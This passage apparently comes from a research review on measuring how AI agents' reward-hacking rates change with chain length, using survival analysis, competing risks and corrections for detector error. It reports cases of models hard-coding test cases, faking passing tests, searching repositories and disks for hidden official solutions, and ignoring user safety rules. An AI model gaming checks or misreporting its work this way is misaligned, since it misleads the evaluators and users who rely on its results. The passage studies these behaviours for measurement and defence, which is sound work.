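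Nothing suggests the classifier is that bad, but the audit is too small to rule it out. To bring the upper limit below 1%, an auditor would have to check 368 unflagged runs and find no misses. Even then, both the classifier and the auditor could miss exploits that left no trace in the logs.

An evaluator who knows a detector's error rates can correct for them. Let θ be the true exploit rate. Let q₁ be the detector's sensitivity, the share of runs with exploits that it flags, and q₀ its specificity, the share of clean runs that it leaves unflagged. The detector then flags a share p of all runs:

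p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978 and originally corrected disease rates for imperfect tests:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this correction to model judges. Suppose a judge with METR's error rates (83.3% sensitivity and 95.4% specificity) flags 10% of a model's runs. The estimated share of runs that contain an exploit is then (0.100 + 0.954 − 1) / (0.954 + 0.833 − 1) = 0.054 / 0.787, or 6.9%, and about four in ten flags would be false alarms. With these error rates, the uncorrected figure is too high when the true rate is below about 22% and too low when it is above that.

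The correction fails when few or no runs are flagged. If the same judge flagged only 4% of runs, the formula would give a negative exploit rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated check that reported no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23, and the formula couldn't recover any of them. It also can't show whether RHB's classifier missed exploits by the two Claude models with rates of zero.

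The error rates must also match the runs they are applied to. For example, a sensitivity measured per step doesn't fit an exploit rate per chain. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that applying the same error rates to two models can reverse the comparison between them. The formula divides by q₀ + q₁ − 1, so a mismatch in error rates has a larger effect when this value is small. In one test on biology questions, the value for the same judge was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. Using the same error rates for short and long chains could likewise reverse the comparison between them.

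### How detector errors change the curve

False alarms accumulate as a chain gets longer. If a detector wrongly flags each honest step with probability f, and these errors are independent, it flags an honest chain of L steps with probability 1 − (1 − f)^L. For f = 0.3%, this probability rises from 0.3% for one step to 1.5% for five and 2.1% for seven, so the measured exploit rate increases about sevenfold even though no agent has cheated.

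False alarms probably don't explain most of the rise in RHB. The average exploit rate on its five-step chains was 8.1%, far above the 1.5% expected from false alarms. But the 0.3% estimate of f is uncertain. The audit found three false positives in 50 flagged runs, and the true share could be as high as 16.5%. In that case, f would be about 0.8%, and about 4% of five-step chains would be false alarms, half the measured rate. Both calculations assume that the audit's error rate applies to each step and that later steps are no more prone to false alarms than earlier ones.

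If a judge misses more exploits in long transcripts, the measured curve will be too flat. But a long chain may also contain several exploits, and one flag is enough to count it, which makes the curve too steep. For example, a detector that catches 80% of exploits, with independent misses, will flag 80% of chains that contain one exploit and 96% of chains that contain two.

To measure these effects, evaluators would have to test the detector separately at each chain length. Measuring false alarms requires chains that a human has checked and found honest. To measure misses, evaluators can insert exploits into honest transcripts, as *Aligning Autoresearch* did for some of its examples, and count how many the detector finds. Thaman doesn't report how many of the 100 audited runs were chains or how long those chains were, so it is unclear whether detector errors make RHB's curve too steep or too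 flat.

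## How risk per step becomes a rate per chain

Real exploits accumulate over a chain in the same way as false alarms. Suppose an agent cheats with probability p at each step, whatever happened before. It gets through one step without an exploit with probability 1 − p, through two with probability (1 − p)², and through L steps with probability (1 − p)^L. The any-exploit rate, which is the probability that a chain of L steps contains at least one exploit, is therefore

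1 − (1 − p)^L

For p = 3%, this gives:

| Steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any-exploit rate | 3.0% | 5.9% | 8.7% | 11.5% | 14.1% | 16.7% | 19.2% |

The rate at seven steps is more than six times the rate at one, even though this agent is as inclined to cheat at the seventh step as at the first. A rising any-exploit curve therefore doesn't show that agents become more inclined to cheat as they go on, which would require the risk per step to rise.

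Over so few steps, a constant risk produces an almost straight line. The first step adds 3.0 percentage points, and the seventh adds only 2.5 because a few chains already contain an exploit by then. A curve that gets steeper with length is more interesting because a constant risk can't produce one.

If the risk differs from step to step, write h_t for the per-step hazard, the probability that the first exploit occurs at step t in a run that has had none until then. As long as no run ends early, the any-exploit rate is

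F(L) = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_L)

An evaluator can also work backwards from the curve to the hazard:

h_t = (F(t) − F(t − 1)) / (1 − F(t − 1))

Suppose 10% of four-step chains and 19% of five-step chains contain an exploit. The fifth step then adds 9 percentage points, and 90% of chains were still clean before it, so its hazard is 9/90, or 10%. The first four steps have an average hazard of 2.6% per step. This calculation assumes that the five-step chains begin with the same four steps and that agents behave the same way on them, which may not be true.

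The product formula doesn't require the steps to be independent, because each hazard already takes the earlier steps into account. Independence matters when an evaluator measures p on separate tasks and uses it to predict the rate for a chain. If half of all runs cheat with probability 6% per step and the other half never do, the average on single steps is 3%, but the rate over seven steps is 17.6%, not 19.2%. In the extreme case where 3% of runs cheat at every step and the rest never do, the any-exploit rate is 3% at every length. (Mixing models with different hazards affects a pooled curve in the same way.)

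### Estimating the hazard from logs

The methods for estimating hazards come from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that medical researchers use to study how long patients live. The tutorial *Survival prediction models* explains that when time is divided into separate steps, the hazard is a probability. An evaluator estimates the hazard at a step by taking the runs that reach it without an exploit, called the risk set, and calculating the fraction that exploit at that step.

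Here are invented results for 100 runs of a five-step chain:

| Step | Runs at risk | First exploits | Ended for other reasons | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2 | 8 | 2.0% |
| 2 | 90 | 2 | 8 | 2.2% |
| 3 | 80 | 2 | 8 | 2.5% |
| 4 | 70 | 2 | 8 | 2.9% |
| 5 | 60 | 6 | 4 | 10.0% |

Each of the first four steps has two exploits, but the hazard rises slightly from step to step because fewer runs remain in the risk set. A run leaves the risk set at its first exploit, even if the agent keeps working, so later exploits in the same run aren't counted.

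To compare models or prompts, evaluators can fit a regression to the same data. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) did this in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, using a version of the marshmallow test, in which psychologists offered children a second sweet if they could wait before eating the first. At each of 20 steps, an agent could either wait or say "I eat the marshmallow", which ended the episode. Agents that waited at every step received two marshmallows. The researchers ran 84,540 trajectories with eight models and 64 combinations of conditions, such as the persona the agent had to adopt.

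Their data has one row for each step of each trajectory. An agent that eats at the third step contributes three rows, with outcomes 0, 0 and 1. An agent that never eats contributes twenty rows of zeros, and its trajectory is censored at step 20, since nobody knows what it would have done at step 21. They then fitted a logistic regression to all the rows:

log(h / (1 − h)) = α_t + Xβ

The left side is the log odds of eating at step t, given that the agent has waited until then. Each step has its own term α_t, so the hazard can rise and fall freely over time. X describes the model and the experimental condition, and β measures how much each shifts the odds.

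Telling an agent to act as a child rather than an adult multiplied its odds of eating by 8.65. At a step where the adult's hazard is 1%, the child's would be about 8%. Letting agents see what the others were doing had almost no effect on the odds.

Models differed a lot in when they failed. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini had a nearly flat hazard. Others, including Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, had a spike at the start, while Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had spikes both early and late. Overall, 6.2% of agents ate at the first step, about a third of all those that ever did. A single failure rate for the whole episode would hide these differences, and a short test would miss the late failures of Llama and Devstral.

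The rules allow eating the marshmallow, so it is not reward hacking, and only the method carries over to exploits. The pooled regression is also limited because it uses one set of step terms for all eight models. It can fit a higher hazard for one model than another throughout, but it can't fit an early spike for one and a late spike for another. That would require separate step terms for each model.

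RHB is too small for such a regression. Its 35 chains per model contain at most 140 steps, and many models would have no exploits at some steps. The estimate of α_t for such a step diverges to minus infinity. A simpler regression could replace the separate step terms with a single slope, which would at least test whether the hazard tends to rise.

### Steps with unequal opportunities

Unlike the marshmallow task, a work task doesn't offer the same temptation at every step. Suppose a seven-step chain has weaknesses at the second and fifth steps, and an agent exploits each with probability 6%. The any-exploit rate is zero after one step, 6% after two to four steps, and 11.6% after five or more. The rate jumps at the fifth step even though the agent is no more inclined to cheat there than at the second.

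The remedy is to count opportunities instead of steps. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a related failure, in which an agent forgets a safety rule the user gave much earlier. For example, a user asks an agent to clean up an inbox but to get approval before deleting anything. After a long, harmless conversation about other things, the user asks the agent to resume, and it deletes emails without asking. The paper defines the hazard at each "safety-critical opportunity", a point where the agent could break the rule, so the harmless conversation doesn't count.

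In the tests, the conversation in between lasted 56 to 160 turns. When the rule appeared only in the earlier history, GPT-5.5 completed the task but broke the rule in 12.4% of runs. If the agent has only one opportunity to break the rule, after 100 turns, that is about 0.12% per turn. Adding another 100 turns of small talk before that opportunity would halve the per-turn rate without making the agent any safer.

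Counting opportunities also lets researchers test whether length itself changes behaviour. Shen and colleagues gave agents the same 103 scenarios with short and long histories. GPT-5.5 completed the task unsafely in 1.0% of runs with a short history and no reminder of the rule, and in the same share with a long history and a reminder. Across the five models they tested through commercial interfaces, the rate without a reminder was 0% to 5.8% after a short history and 8.9% to 12.4% after a long one. The agents had the same task, and so presumably the same opportunities, but were more likely to complete it unsafely after a long history. This is much better evidence of a rising hazard than a rising any-exploit curve would be, although forgetting a rule is different from gaming a score.

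Shen and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the accumulated risk. If the hazard is at least ε at every opportunity, whatever happened before, the probability of at least one violation in n opportunities is at least

1 − (1 − ε)^n

The proof goes one opportunity at a time. Among the runs that are still safe, at most a share 1 − ε stays safe through the next opportunity, so at most (1 − ε)^n stay safe through all n. The opportunities need not be independent, although the usual derivation of the compounding formula assumes they are. But the limit does require the hazard to stay above some fixed positive value. If the hazard starts at 3% and halves at each opportunity, the total risk never exceeds 6%, however long the agent works.

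For reward hacking, the evaluator would have to list the weaknesses open at each step before the runs begin, because a list based on observed exploits would omit every opportunity the agents passed up. Even a careful list will miss some weaknesses, and some weaknesses don't belong to any one step. RHB's metadata folder, for example, may be accessible throughout a chain, giving the agent a new opportunity at every step.

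### Runs that end early

Crashes, timeouts and early stops are competing events: they end a run before the agent has had the chance to cheat. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, offers a model that takes them into account. Bouke is concerned with agents that act outside the scope their operators approved. In this model, an agent makes one attempt after another until its budget of attempts runs out. Each attempt ends the run in approved completion, a safe stop or an escape from the approved scope, or else the run continues. (A safe stop means that the agent declares the task impossible or hands it to a human.)

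The model carries over to chains if an attempt is a step, the budget is the chain length, and an escape is an exploit. Let h_t be the exploit hazard as before, and o_t the probability that the run ends at step t for any other reason. The probability of an exploit within L steps, known as the cumulative incidence, is then

F(L) = Σ h_t × (1 − h₁ − o₁) … (1 − h_{t−1} − o_{t−1}), summed over t = 1, …, L

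Each term is the probability that a run reaches step t without an exploit and that the agent then cheats. If both hazards are constant, the sum simplifies to

F(L) = h / (h + o) × [1 − (1 − h − o)^L]

Take two agents with the same exploit hazard of 2% per step. The fragile one stops or fails 10% of the time at each step, and the durable one 1% of the time. Over seven steps, the fragile agent's any-exploit rate is

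0.02 / 0.12 × (1 − 0.88⁷) = 9.9%

and the durable agent's is

0.02 / 0.03 × (1 − 0.97⁷) = 12.8%

The durable agent looks worse only because it runs for longer and so has more opportunities to exploit. Over 20 steps the gap is much wider, with rates of 15.4% for the fragile agent and 30.4% for the durable one. Ranking agents by these rates can even put them in the wrong order. If the fragile agent's exploit hazard were 2.5%, a quarter higher than the durable agent's, its rate over seven steps would still be lower (12.1% against 12.8%).

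Bouke also rearranges the formula to find the longest budget that keeps the risk below a chosen limit. With a limit of 10%, the fragile agent in this example could work for seven steps and the durable one for only five. The fragile agent gets more steps because it fails so often. The any-exploit rate is still the right figure for someone who deploys an agent, because it is the share of jobs that will contain an exploit, but the hazard is better for measuring how inclined a model is to cheat.

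Some competing events are desirable. On one set of impossible tasks in ImpossibleBench, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% when it could flag a task for a human instead. The model may have stopped in cases where it would otherwise have cheated, but Bouke points out that the option may also have changed how inclined it was to cheat. The published totals can't separate the two effects.

### Competing events and censoring

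In the invented results, 14 of the 100 runs contained an exploit. An evaluator would get a higher figure by treating early endings as censored, like the marshmallow trajectories that reached step 20, to remove their effect. The standard Kaplan–Meier method would multiply the probabilities of surviving each step, giving 1 − 0.98 × 0.978 × 0.975 × 0.971 × 0.90, or 18.3%.

Medical statisticians know this problem well. *Pitfalls and perils of survival analysis under incorrect assumptions*, an article on COVID-19 data, warns that the Kaplan–Meier method overestimates the incidence of an event when other events compete with it. The 18.3% is instead an estimate of how many runs would contain an exploit if none ended early. Even then, the method assumes that whatever causes the censoring is unrelated to when the event would have happened, as Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2004) explain in *A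 note on competing risks in survival data analysis*. This assumption is doubtful for agents, because an agent that gives up at step three was probably struggling, and a struggling agent may be more likely to have cheated at step four.

Time limits are harder to classify. Bouke treats an exhausted budget as censoring, but only if the limit is fixed in advance and doesn't depend on how the run goes. A seven-step limit meets this condition, but a 15-minute limit doesn't if the evaluator measures progress in steps, because slow agents reach it at an earlier step than fast ones. It is therefore better to treat a mid-chain timeout as a competing event. Thaman's rule of marking timeouts and crashes as failures works for the success rate, but it loses the step at which the run ended.

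A regression can handle several kinds of ending if the outcome of each row is "continue", "exploit" or "other ending" instead of zero or one. *A review on competing risks methods for survival analysis* (2022) describes fitting such data with multinomial logistic regression, which allows more than two outcomes. A simpler approach, covered in *Reduction Techniques for Survival Analysis* (2025), is to fit a separate model for each kind of ending. Separate models ignore the constraint that the probabilities at each step must add up to one. *Discrete-time Competing-Risks Regression with or without Penalization* (2023) notes that, because of this constraint, the likelihood can't be separated by type of event in discrete time, although it can in continuous time. With hazards of a few per cent, the two approaches should give similar results.

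Studies also need a rule for handling malformed output. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026), a companion to the marshmallow study by the same group, excludes steps where the agent's answer had the wrong format. This was harmless in the main study, where only 15 trajectories were invalid. In long tasks with real tools, malformed commands are common, and probably more so when an agent is struggling, so excluding them could bias the hazard estimate.

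### When longer chains show fewer exploits

The any-exploit rate can't fall with length, whatever the hazards are, if the longer chains begin with the same steps as the shorter ones and agents behave the same way on those steps. This is because a chain with an exploit in its first five steps also has one in its first seven. Bouke states the equivalent result that a larger budget never lowers the probability of an escape.

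A measured curve that falls therefore needs an explanation. The simplest is noise, since a single chain moves a model's rate in RHB by 20 percentage points. Another is that the long chains contain different tasks, for instance because they come from another family or start at a different step. A detector that misses more exploits in long transcripts would have the same effect. (The average curve in RHB levels off or dips slightly at six and seven steps.)

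Early endings can also make the curve fall, but only if they become more common on the shared steps. Suppose the exploit hazard is always 2% per step. If 1% of runs end for other reasons at each step of a four-step chain, 7.6% of chains contain an exploit. If a seven-step chain overwhelms agents and 30% of runs end this way at each step, the figure drops to 5.8%. Finally, agents may behave differently from the start when they know the task is long.

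A curve that never falls passes the check, but this doesn't prove the prefix assumption, which is that agents behave the same way on the shared steps however long the chain is. Zhao (2026), who uses this term in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows how little we can learn about the assumption from final outcomes. (This is a different Zhao from the one who worked on SpecBench.) Suppose 8% of four-step chains and 20% of seven-step chains contain an exploit. Agents might get worse as they go on, with a hazard of 2.1% at each of the first four steps and 4.6% at each of the last three. Or they might be worse from the beginning in long chains, with a constant hazard of 3.1% per step, compared with 2.1% in short chains. Both explanations fit the curve equally well.

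Zhao tested the assumption on ordinary errors, and it failed. The task was a chain of calculations in which each number depended on the previous one and on two lists of coefficients. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. Most of the difference came from the longer lists in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when it had to continue to step 96.

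These were arithmetic errors, and the models had no tools and no opportunity to cheat. But if a longer assignment makes even the early steps harder, and agents cheat more when honest work is hard, exploits could also become more common on the early steps of long chains. Calculating hazards backward from the curve would then wrongly attribute some of the increase to the later steps.

To test whether chain length changes the risk in early steps, an evaluator can record whether each run is still free of exploits at a fixed checkpoint, say after step four, in both short and long chains. The test is sharper if both lengths use the same task instances. For each instance, the evaluator compares the share of runs with an exploit by step four in the short and long versions. If length makes no difference, each gap between the shares is as likely to be positive as negative. The evaluator can therefore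 flip the signs of the gaps at random thousands of times and see how often the average is at least as large as the real one. In Zhao's first experiment, the short version did better for 65 instances, worse for 17 and equally well for 18. The prompts must differ only in length, or the test will also pick up the other differences.

### What a log must record

Few evaluations publish enough to do any of this. Bouke examined 102 evaluations of AI agents from January 2025 to September 2026, and none published every field needed to estimate the full process. Of these, 87 recorded some kind of violation, either an action outside the approved scope or a breach of the task's specification. Only 26 treated a safe stop as a separate outcome, and only 20 did both. Seventy-nine did not distinguish running out of budget from failing, which makes it impossible to tell how many runs were still at risk at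 each step.

The evaluations also measured attempts in different units. Bouke counted 17, ranging from a single tool call to a minute of clock time, so even the evaluations with good records don't produce comparable hazards. Only 26 evaluations released records of individual steps, and six of those released only partial records. The evaluation that came closest to meeting all the requirements released 840 trajectories and separated blocked violations from successful ones, but it didn't record whether agents stopped on their own.

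Some of these counts are uncertain. When a second reader checked 30 of the evaluations, the two readers agreed only half the time on the unit of attempt, and only half the time on whether step records were available. Bouke then went back to the sources for 50 evaluations, including all those with step records, but the other 52 rest on a single reading. Evaluations that didn't mention a distinction were also counted as not making it. The main conclusion still holds, because none of the evaluations with step records meets all the conditions even if every unclear answer is resolved in the evaluation's favour.

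The log should include blocked attempts so that evaluators can distinguish the agent's behaviour from the weakness of its environment. Bouke writes the escape hazard as a product, e = ab, where a is the probability that the agent tries something out of scope and b is the probability that the attempt succeeds. An agent that tries at 10% of steps and succeeds in a fifth of those attempts has the same 2% hazard as one that tries at 2% of steps and always succeeds. Better defences would help greatly with the first agent, but the second is much less inclined to cheat. The two factors are not fully independent, because a blocked agent may try more often or give up.

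Failed attempts to stop are easy to overlook because a log that records only how runs end omits them. In one incident that Bouke describes, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, but a misconfiguration kept the command from working. The model tried to give up seven more times.

The following list adapts Bouke's to chained tasks and adds the opportunities that Shen and colleagues count:

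| What to record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Assigned chain length, and the step number of every action | Finding the step of the first exploit |
| Known weaknesses open at each step | Calculating the hazard per opportunity |
| Every exploit attempt, and whether it succeeded | Separating the agent's behaviour from the environment's weakness |
| Every attempt to stop, and whether the harness allowed it | Recognising agents that tried to give up |
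| The step at which the run ended, and why | Counting the runs at risk and the competing events |
| Whether an honest solution was possible | Keeping impossible tasks apart from merely hard ones |
| Limits on steps and time, and whether the agent knew them | Judging whether the hazard applies to other lengths |
| Model, scaffold, task instance and seed | Grouping runs that are not independent |

If the promised release of RHB's logs marks where each step begins, other researchers could find the first exploit in each chain and count how many runs had reached each step without an earlier exploit. They could then check whether the hazard rises at the fifth step, instead of inferring it from the shape of the curve.

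## What the measured curves show and whether length is the cause

The average exploit rate in RHB is low for chains of one or two steps, rises moderately up to four, jumps at five, and levels off or dips slightly at six and seven. At five steps, it is 8.1% for the main tasks and 2.3% for chains of the small MicroRHB tasks, which Thaman says follow the same qualitative trend. The paper gives no other numerical values for the average curves.

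A constant risk per step is the natural baseline. If agents cheated with the same probability at every step, 8.1% after five steps would imply 1 − (1 − 0.081)^(1/5), or about 1.7% per step. The table compares the resulting curve with Thaman's description of the measured one:

| Steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk | 1.7% | 3.3% | 4.9% | 6.5% | 8.1% | 9.6% | 11.2% |
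| RHB | low | low | moderate | moderate | 8.1% | level or slightly lower | level or slightly lower |

Simple compounding produces neither the jump nor the plateau. But at seven steps the two curves differ by only about two chains out of 65. Each length has five chains for each of 13 models, so 8.1% is about five chains with an exploit and 11.2% is about seven. If the true rate at seven steps were 11.2%, five or fewer chains would contain an exploit about a quarter of the time.

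The 8.1% doesn't quite fit the stated sample either. If five of the 65 chains contained an exploit, the rate would be 7.7%, and if six did, it would be 9.2%. Five chains per model in each of the four task families would fit, since 21 of 260 is 8.1%, but Thaman gives a total of 35 chains per model over all seven lengths, which rules this out. With 65 chains, the claim that the jump appears in all four families rests on about 16 chains per family at five steps, only one or two of which contain an exploit.

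Thaman also reports a much steeper slope for reasoning models such as o3. Compounding alone would produce this difference. As a task grows from one step to seven, a constant risk of 0.2% per step raises the any-exploit rate from 0.2% to 1.4%, while a constant risk of 3% raises it from 3% to 19.2%. The 3% line looks far steeper on a plot, although neither agent's risk per step changes with length.

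### Chains compared with separate steps

In RHB, chains seem to contain exploits less often than the rates on separate steps would predict. If length made agents more inclined to cheat, chains should contain them more often. The overall exploit rates of the 13 models average 4.6%, and most of the runs behind them were probably single steps. The width of Thaman's confidence intervals suggests about 275 observations per model, which matches 240 single steps and 35 chains. If each model exploited at its overall rate, independently, on each of five steps, an average of 19% of chains would contain an exploit, more than twice the measured 8.1%.

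Differences between the steps explain some of this gap, because a five-step chain leaves out the sixth step, but they can't easily explain all of it. Even if every single-step exploit had occurred on the fifth and sixth steps, split equally between them, the fifth step alone would have an exploit rate of 13.7%.

The rest may come from runs that cheat at several steps, since each chain counts only once. Agents may also fail before they reach the most tempting steps, and with only 65 chains the measured rate is imprecise. Any of these could hide a real effect of length. Still, the totals show no evidence that working through a chain makes agents cheat more than expected from its individual steps.

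### What changes at the fifth step

Thaman attributes the jump to the hidden checks that begin at the fifth step. Depending on the family, the grader evaluates the model on hidden data, runs the mitigation script on unseen records, measures the program's memory use, or tests the reconstruction on unseen corruptions. Thaman describes this as a change from "produce and self-check" to "produce without verification", which makes shortcuts more attractive.

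On this account, the extra risk comes from one type of step, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that the propensity to exploit increases with chain length. The curve can't separate the effect of length from the effect of the fifth step, because every chain of five or more steps contains that step.

The published task descriptions only partly support the structural explanation. In the performance family, the grader already uses hidden functional tests at the third step and a hidden set of adversarial inputs at the fourth. If hidden checks cause the jump, it should come at three steps in that family, not at five.

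The plateau is another difficulty, because Thaman marks the sixth step in every family as one with a hidden check, so the curve should rise again there. If 3% of four-step chains and 8.1% of five-step chains contain an exploit, the hazard at the fifth step is 5.3%, and the same hazard at the sixth would bring the rate to 12.9%. The measured curve stays flat. Perhaps the runs that were going to cheat on a hidden check had already done so at step five. The sixth steps may also be less opaque than the label suggests. In the log-forensics family, for example, the agent receives the replay logs and a program to run them, so it can test its script before reporting the result.

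The fifth step may also tempt agents simply because an honest solution is hard to find. In the data-pipeline family, the listed inputs are the trained model and a report format, with no data to evaluate the model on, but the reported figures must match those the grader computes on hidden data. In the reconstruction family, the agent must report on corrupted datasets that only the grader has. Unless the full task files contain more than the published summaries, an honest agent can only estimate these results, and invented figures would partly reflect a badly posed task.

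MicroRHB is a useful control because its tasks have no such step. An agent that counts functions or sorts records has all the data it needs to check its answer. If the reward-hacking rate also jumps at five steps in chains of these tasks, hidden checks can't be the reason. If the rate rises smoothly, a constant risk of about 0.5% per step is enough to explain the 2.3%. Thaman says only that the trend is similar, which could describe either pattern.

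Thaman's existing data could probably settle much of this. If the ten instances per family cover all six steps, the 13 models made 520 attempts at a fifth step without the earlier steps in the chain. A high exploit rate in those runs would show that the type of step alone can produce the jump. The paper reports results by model and by family, but not by step.

### Harder work without extra steps

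RHB's hard variants take more work to solve honestly but don't add steps. As the median honest solution grew from 12 tool calls to 23, the average exploit rate across the 13 models doubled from 4.6% to 9.2%.

Doubling the number of tool calls also doubles the agent's chances to cheat. If every call carried the same risk, a cheating rate of 4.6% over 12 calls would rise to 8.6% over 23, close to the measured 9.2%. The additional calls could therefore account for most of the increase in the average.

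The extra calls can't explain the full increase in every model. In the seven models with standard rates above 3%, the rate grew by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, roughly in line with the number of calls. In the four models with standard rates between 0.6% and 0.9%, it grew by a factor of 4.5 to 6.5, which is more than the extra calls can explain. However, each of those low rates is probably based on only two or three exploits, so the larger factors are uncertain.

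Besides the extra decoys and tighter limits, the hard variants have stricter formats and more hidden checks. Thaman says the exploit surface is unchanged, but the hardening policy lists decoys alongside cached answers as material to keep away from agents, so more decoys may mean more to exploit. If Thaman is right about the fifth step, more hidden checks would matter too. The experiment shows that exploit rates can double at a fixed number of steps, but it can't show which of these changes was responsible.

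Games can separate difficulty from length more cleanly. Roth and colleagues tested three games at five levels of difficulty, with ten runs per model at each level, and found more hacks at the harder levels. In the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks one at a time, each additional disk roughly doubles the number of moves needed. A sliding-tile puzzle also tends to need more moves the more it is shuffled, so length and difficulty rise together in both games. In Wordle, the harder levels are shorter, so longer games can't have caused any rise in the hack rate at those levels.

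*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) reports a similar link with difficulty in more recent models. Gui gave nine coding models 20 tasks from the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM, with three runs of each. The models included DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Kimi K3 and, as a baseline, Claude Opus 4.8. The agents could read the code but not edit it, and they had no internet access. Each task came from a bug or request that the project's developers had since dealt with, but Gui had removed all later versions from the code's history so that the agents could not find the official solution there.

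Nearly all the models looked for one anyway. They searched the history for later changes, then the raw storage underneath it, and finally the rest of the disk for a newer copy of the code. They typically started searching when an honest attempt had stalled. In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark and that the fix might still be somewhere in the repository. (Claude Opus 4.8 triggered a flag on only one task, a build problem for which Gui regards the flagged commands as ordinary engineering.)

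No model searched for the answer on two of the simplest tasks, correcting an email address in a copyright notice and adding a missing file-type label. Seven of the eight non-Claude models searched for it when the task was to fix how LLVM writes debugging information. Gui concludes that difficulty triggers these searches.

However, Gui measures difficulty in an unusual way, by the standard deviation of the reward over repeated attempts. This is highest for tasks that agents solve about half the time and zero for tasks they never solve, so it picks out borderline tasks rather than the hardest ones. Gui also selected all 20 tasks to be challenging, which leaves few easy ones for comparison, and doesn't report how much work an honest solution takes. The results fit the idea that agents cheat when they get stuck, but they don't isolate the effect of task length.

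Reward hacking can become less common as tasks get larger. In *BAITBENCH*, which plants shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, judges classed 70.7% of submissions as reward hacking when the dataset had 100 rows, 52.7% at 10,000 rows and 47.9% at 100,000. Honest methods may work better with more data, which would reduce the advantage of the shortcut.

### Code size and the gap between test suites

In SpecBench, the 90th percentile of the gap between visible and hidden pass rates grows by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. Zhao and colleagues found that the largest gap was 21 points on tasks below 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks above 25,000.

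The number of visible tests hardly grows with the size of the task. The short tasks average 5,100 lines of code and 53 visible tests, and the long ones average 45,600 lines and 54 tests. The short tasks therefore have one test for about every 96 lines, compared with one for every 844 in the long tasks. An honest programmer who relied on those tests would also miss far more bugs in the larger programs, so the gap would grow with code size even if no agent cheated.

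As Zhao and colleagues argue, a program that fully meets the specification passes both sets of tests, but honest mistakes also leave a gap between public and hidden scores. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) describe such a case in *Multi-step SWE*, which tested current models on chains of 5 to 15 programming steps in a single codebase, with each step starting from the agent's own earlier code. In one run, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a web page layout engine that passed every public test but miscalculated the size of floating elements. Two public tests and 22 hidden tests covered floating elements.

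SpecBench would record a gap for this program, although nothing in the account suggests an exploit. Such mistakes appear to be common. In 52% of the failed steps that Zeng and colleagues examined, the agent reported that the work was complete and named no failing check or missing requirement. The agents had often tested their programs only against their own reading of the specification, so their tests did not catch the misreading.

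SpecBench contains deliberate exploits, including the compiler that memorised its test inputs, but the 27-point slope doesn't separate them from other failures. It describes how much visible tests overstate the quality of large programs, which matters to anyone who relies on such tests. Measuring how exploitation changes with code size would require classifying the failures behind the gap and counting the exploits separately.

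### Repeated rounds on the same task

An agent's run can also get longer on the same task if the agent revises its work over many rounds of feedback. Zhao and colleagues tracked the gap in SpecBench over these rounds. The typical gap never disappeared, and for Codex and Claude Code it increased in the later rounds. The 90th percentile also often increased. The typical gap stayed flatter with a search strategy that always kept the version with the best visible score.

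Part of any increase in the gap comes from how it is measured. A program that passes 40% of the visible tests can't have a gap of more than 40 points, even if it fails every hidden test. As the agent fixes visible failures, the largest possible gap grows. An increase over rounds therefore doesn't show that agents cheat more often in later rounds.

*AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, includes a clearer example of cheating under feedback. The model Qwen3.6 had to build an agent that analyses databases. Its score on the development cases rose from 38 to 99 over ten rounds and ended at 96. The agent it built was a 2,073-line script that relied on two hard-coded cases and never called the language model that was supposed to do the analysis. One run isn't enough to estimate how often cheating occurs in each round, but it illustrates how feedback can reward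 hard-coding over a long period.

Roth and colleagues had models play ten consecutive games of Wordle, which comes closer to a test of position because every game is the same type of task. Two of the five models never hacked in this setting, and those that did often played several games first. But a constant risk would also produce many late first hacks. At 10% per game, about two thirds of runs would still be clean after four games. To show that the risk rises, the researchers would need to report the hazard for each game, and 20 runs per model leave little data for that.

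The contents of the earlier work can matter as much as its length. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) showed models programs that another agent had written for different tasks. Some of these programs contained a file that makes failing tests appear to pass. Claude Opus 4.7 hacked in 51.5% of its submissions after seeing three of the agent's programs, and in 84.9% after seeing ten. Claude Opus 5's rate rose only from 15.1% to 17.4%, and GPT-5.5's stayed below 1%. Models produced almost no hacks after seeing programs from control agents, which had received only part of the training that led the first agent to hack.

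When a single agent works through a chain, imitating its own exploits can't raise the any-exploit rate, because the first exploit is enough for the chain to count toward that rate. Imitation can raise the rate when an agent inherits files that contain other agents' exploits. An experiment that varies the amount of earlier work must therefore use work that is free of exploits, or it will measure imitation.

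### The same steps in short and long tasks

The most careful experiments on length so far concern ordinary errors. Zhao compared short and long chains of calculations in four preregistered experiments. Each experiment used 100 new problems, each run eight times at each length. The first half of the long version was identical to the short version, so any difference in accuracy on those steps had to come from the rest of the task.

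| Experiment | Model | Lengths compared | Loss of accuracy on the shared steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 15.5 points |
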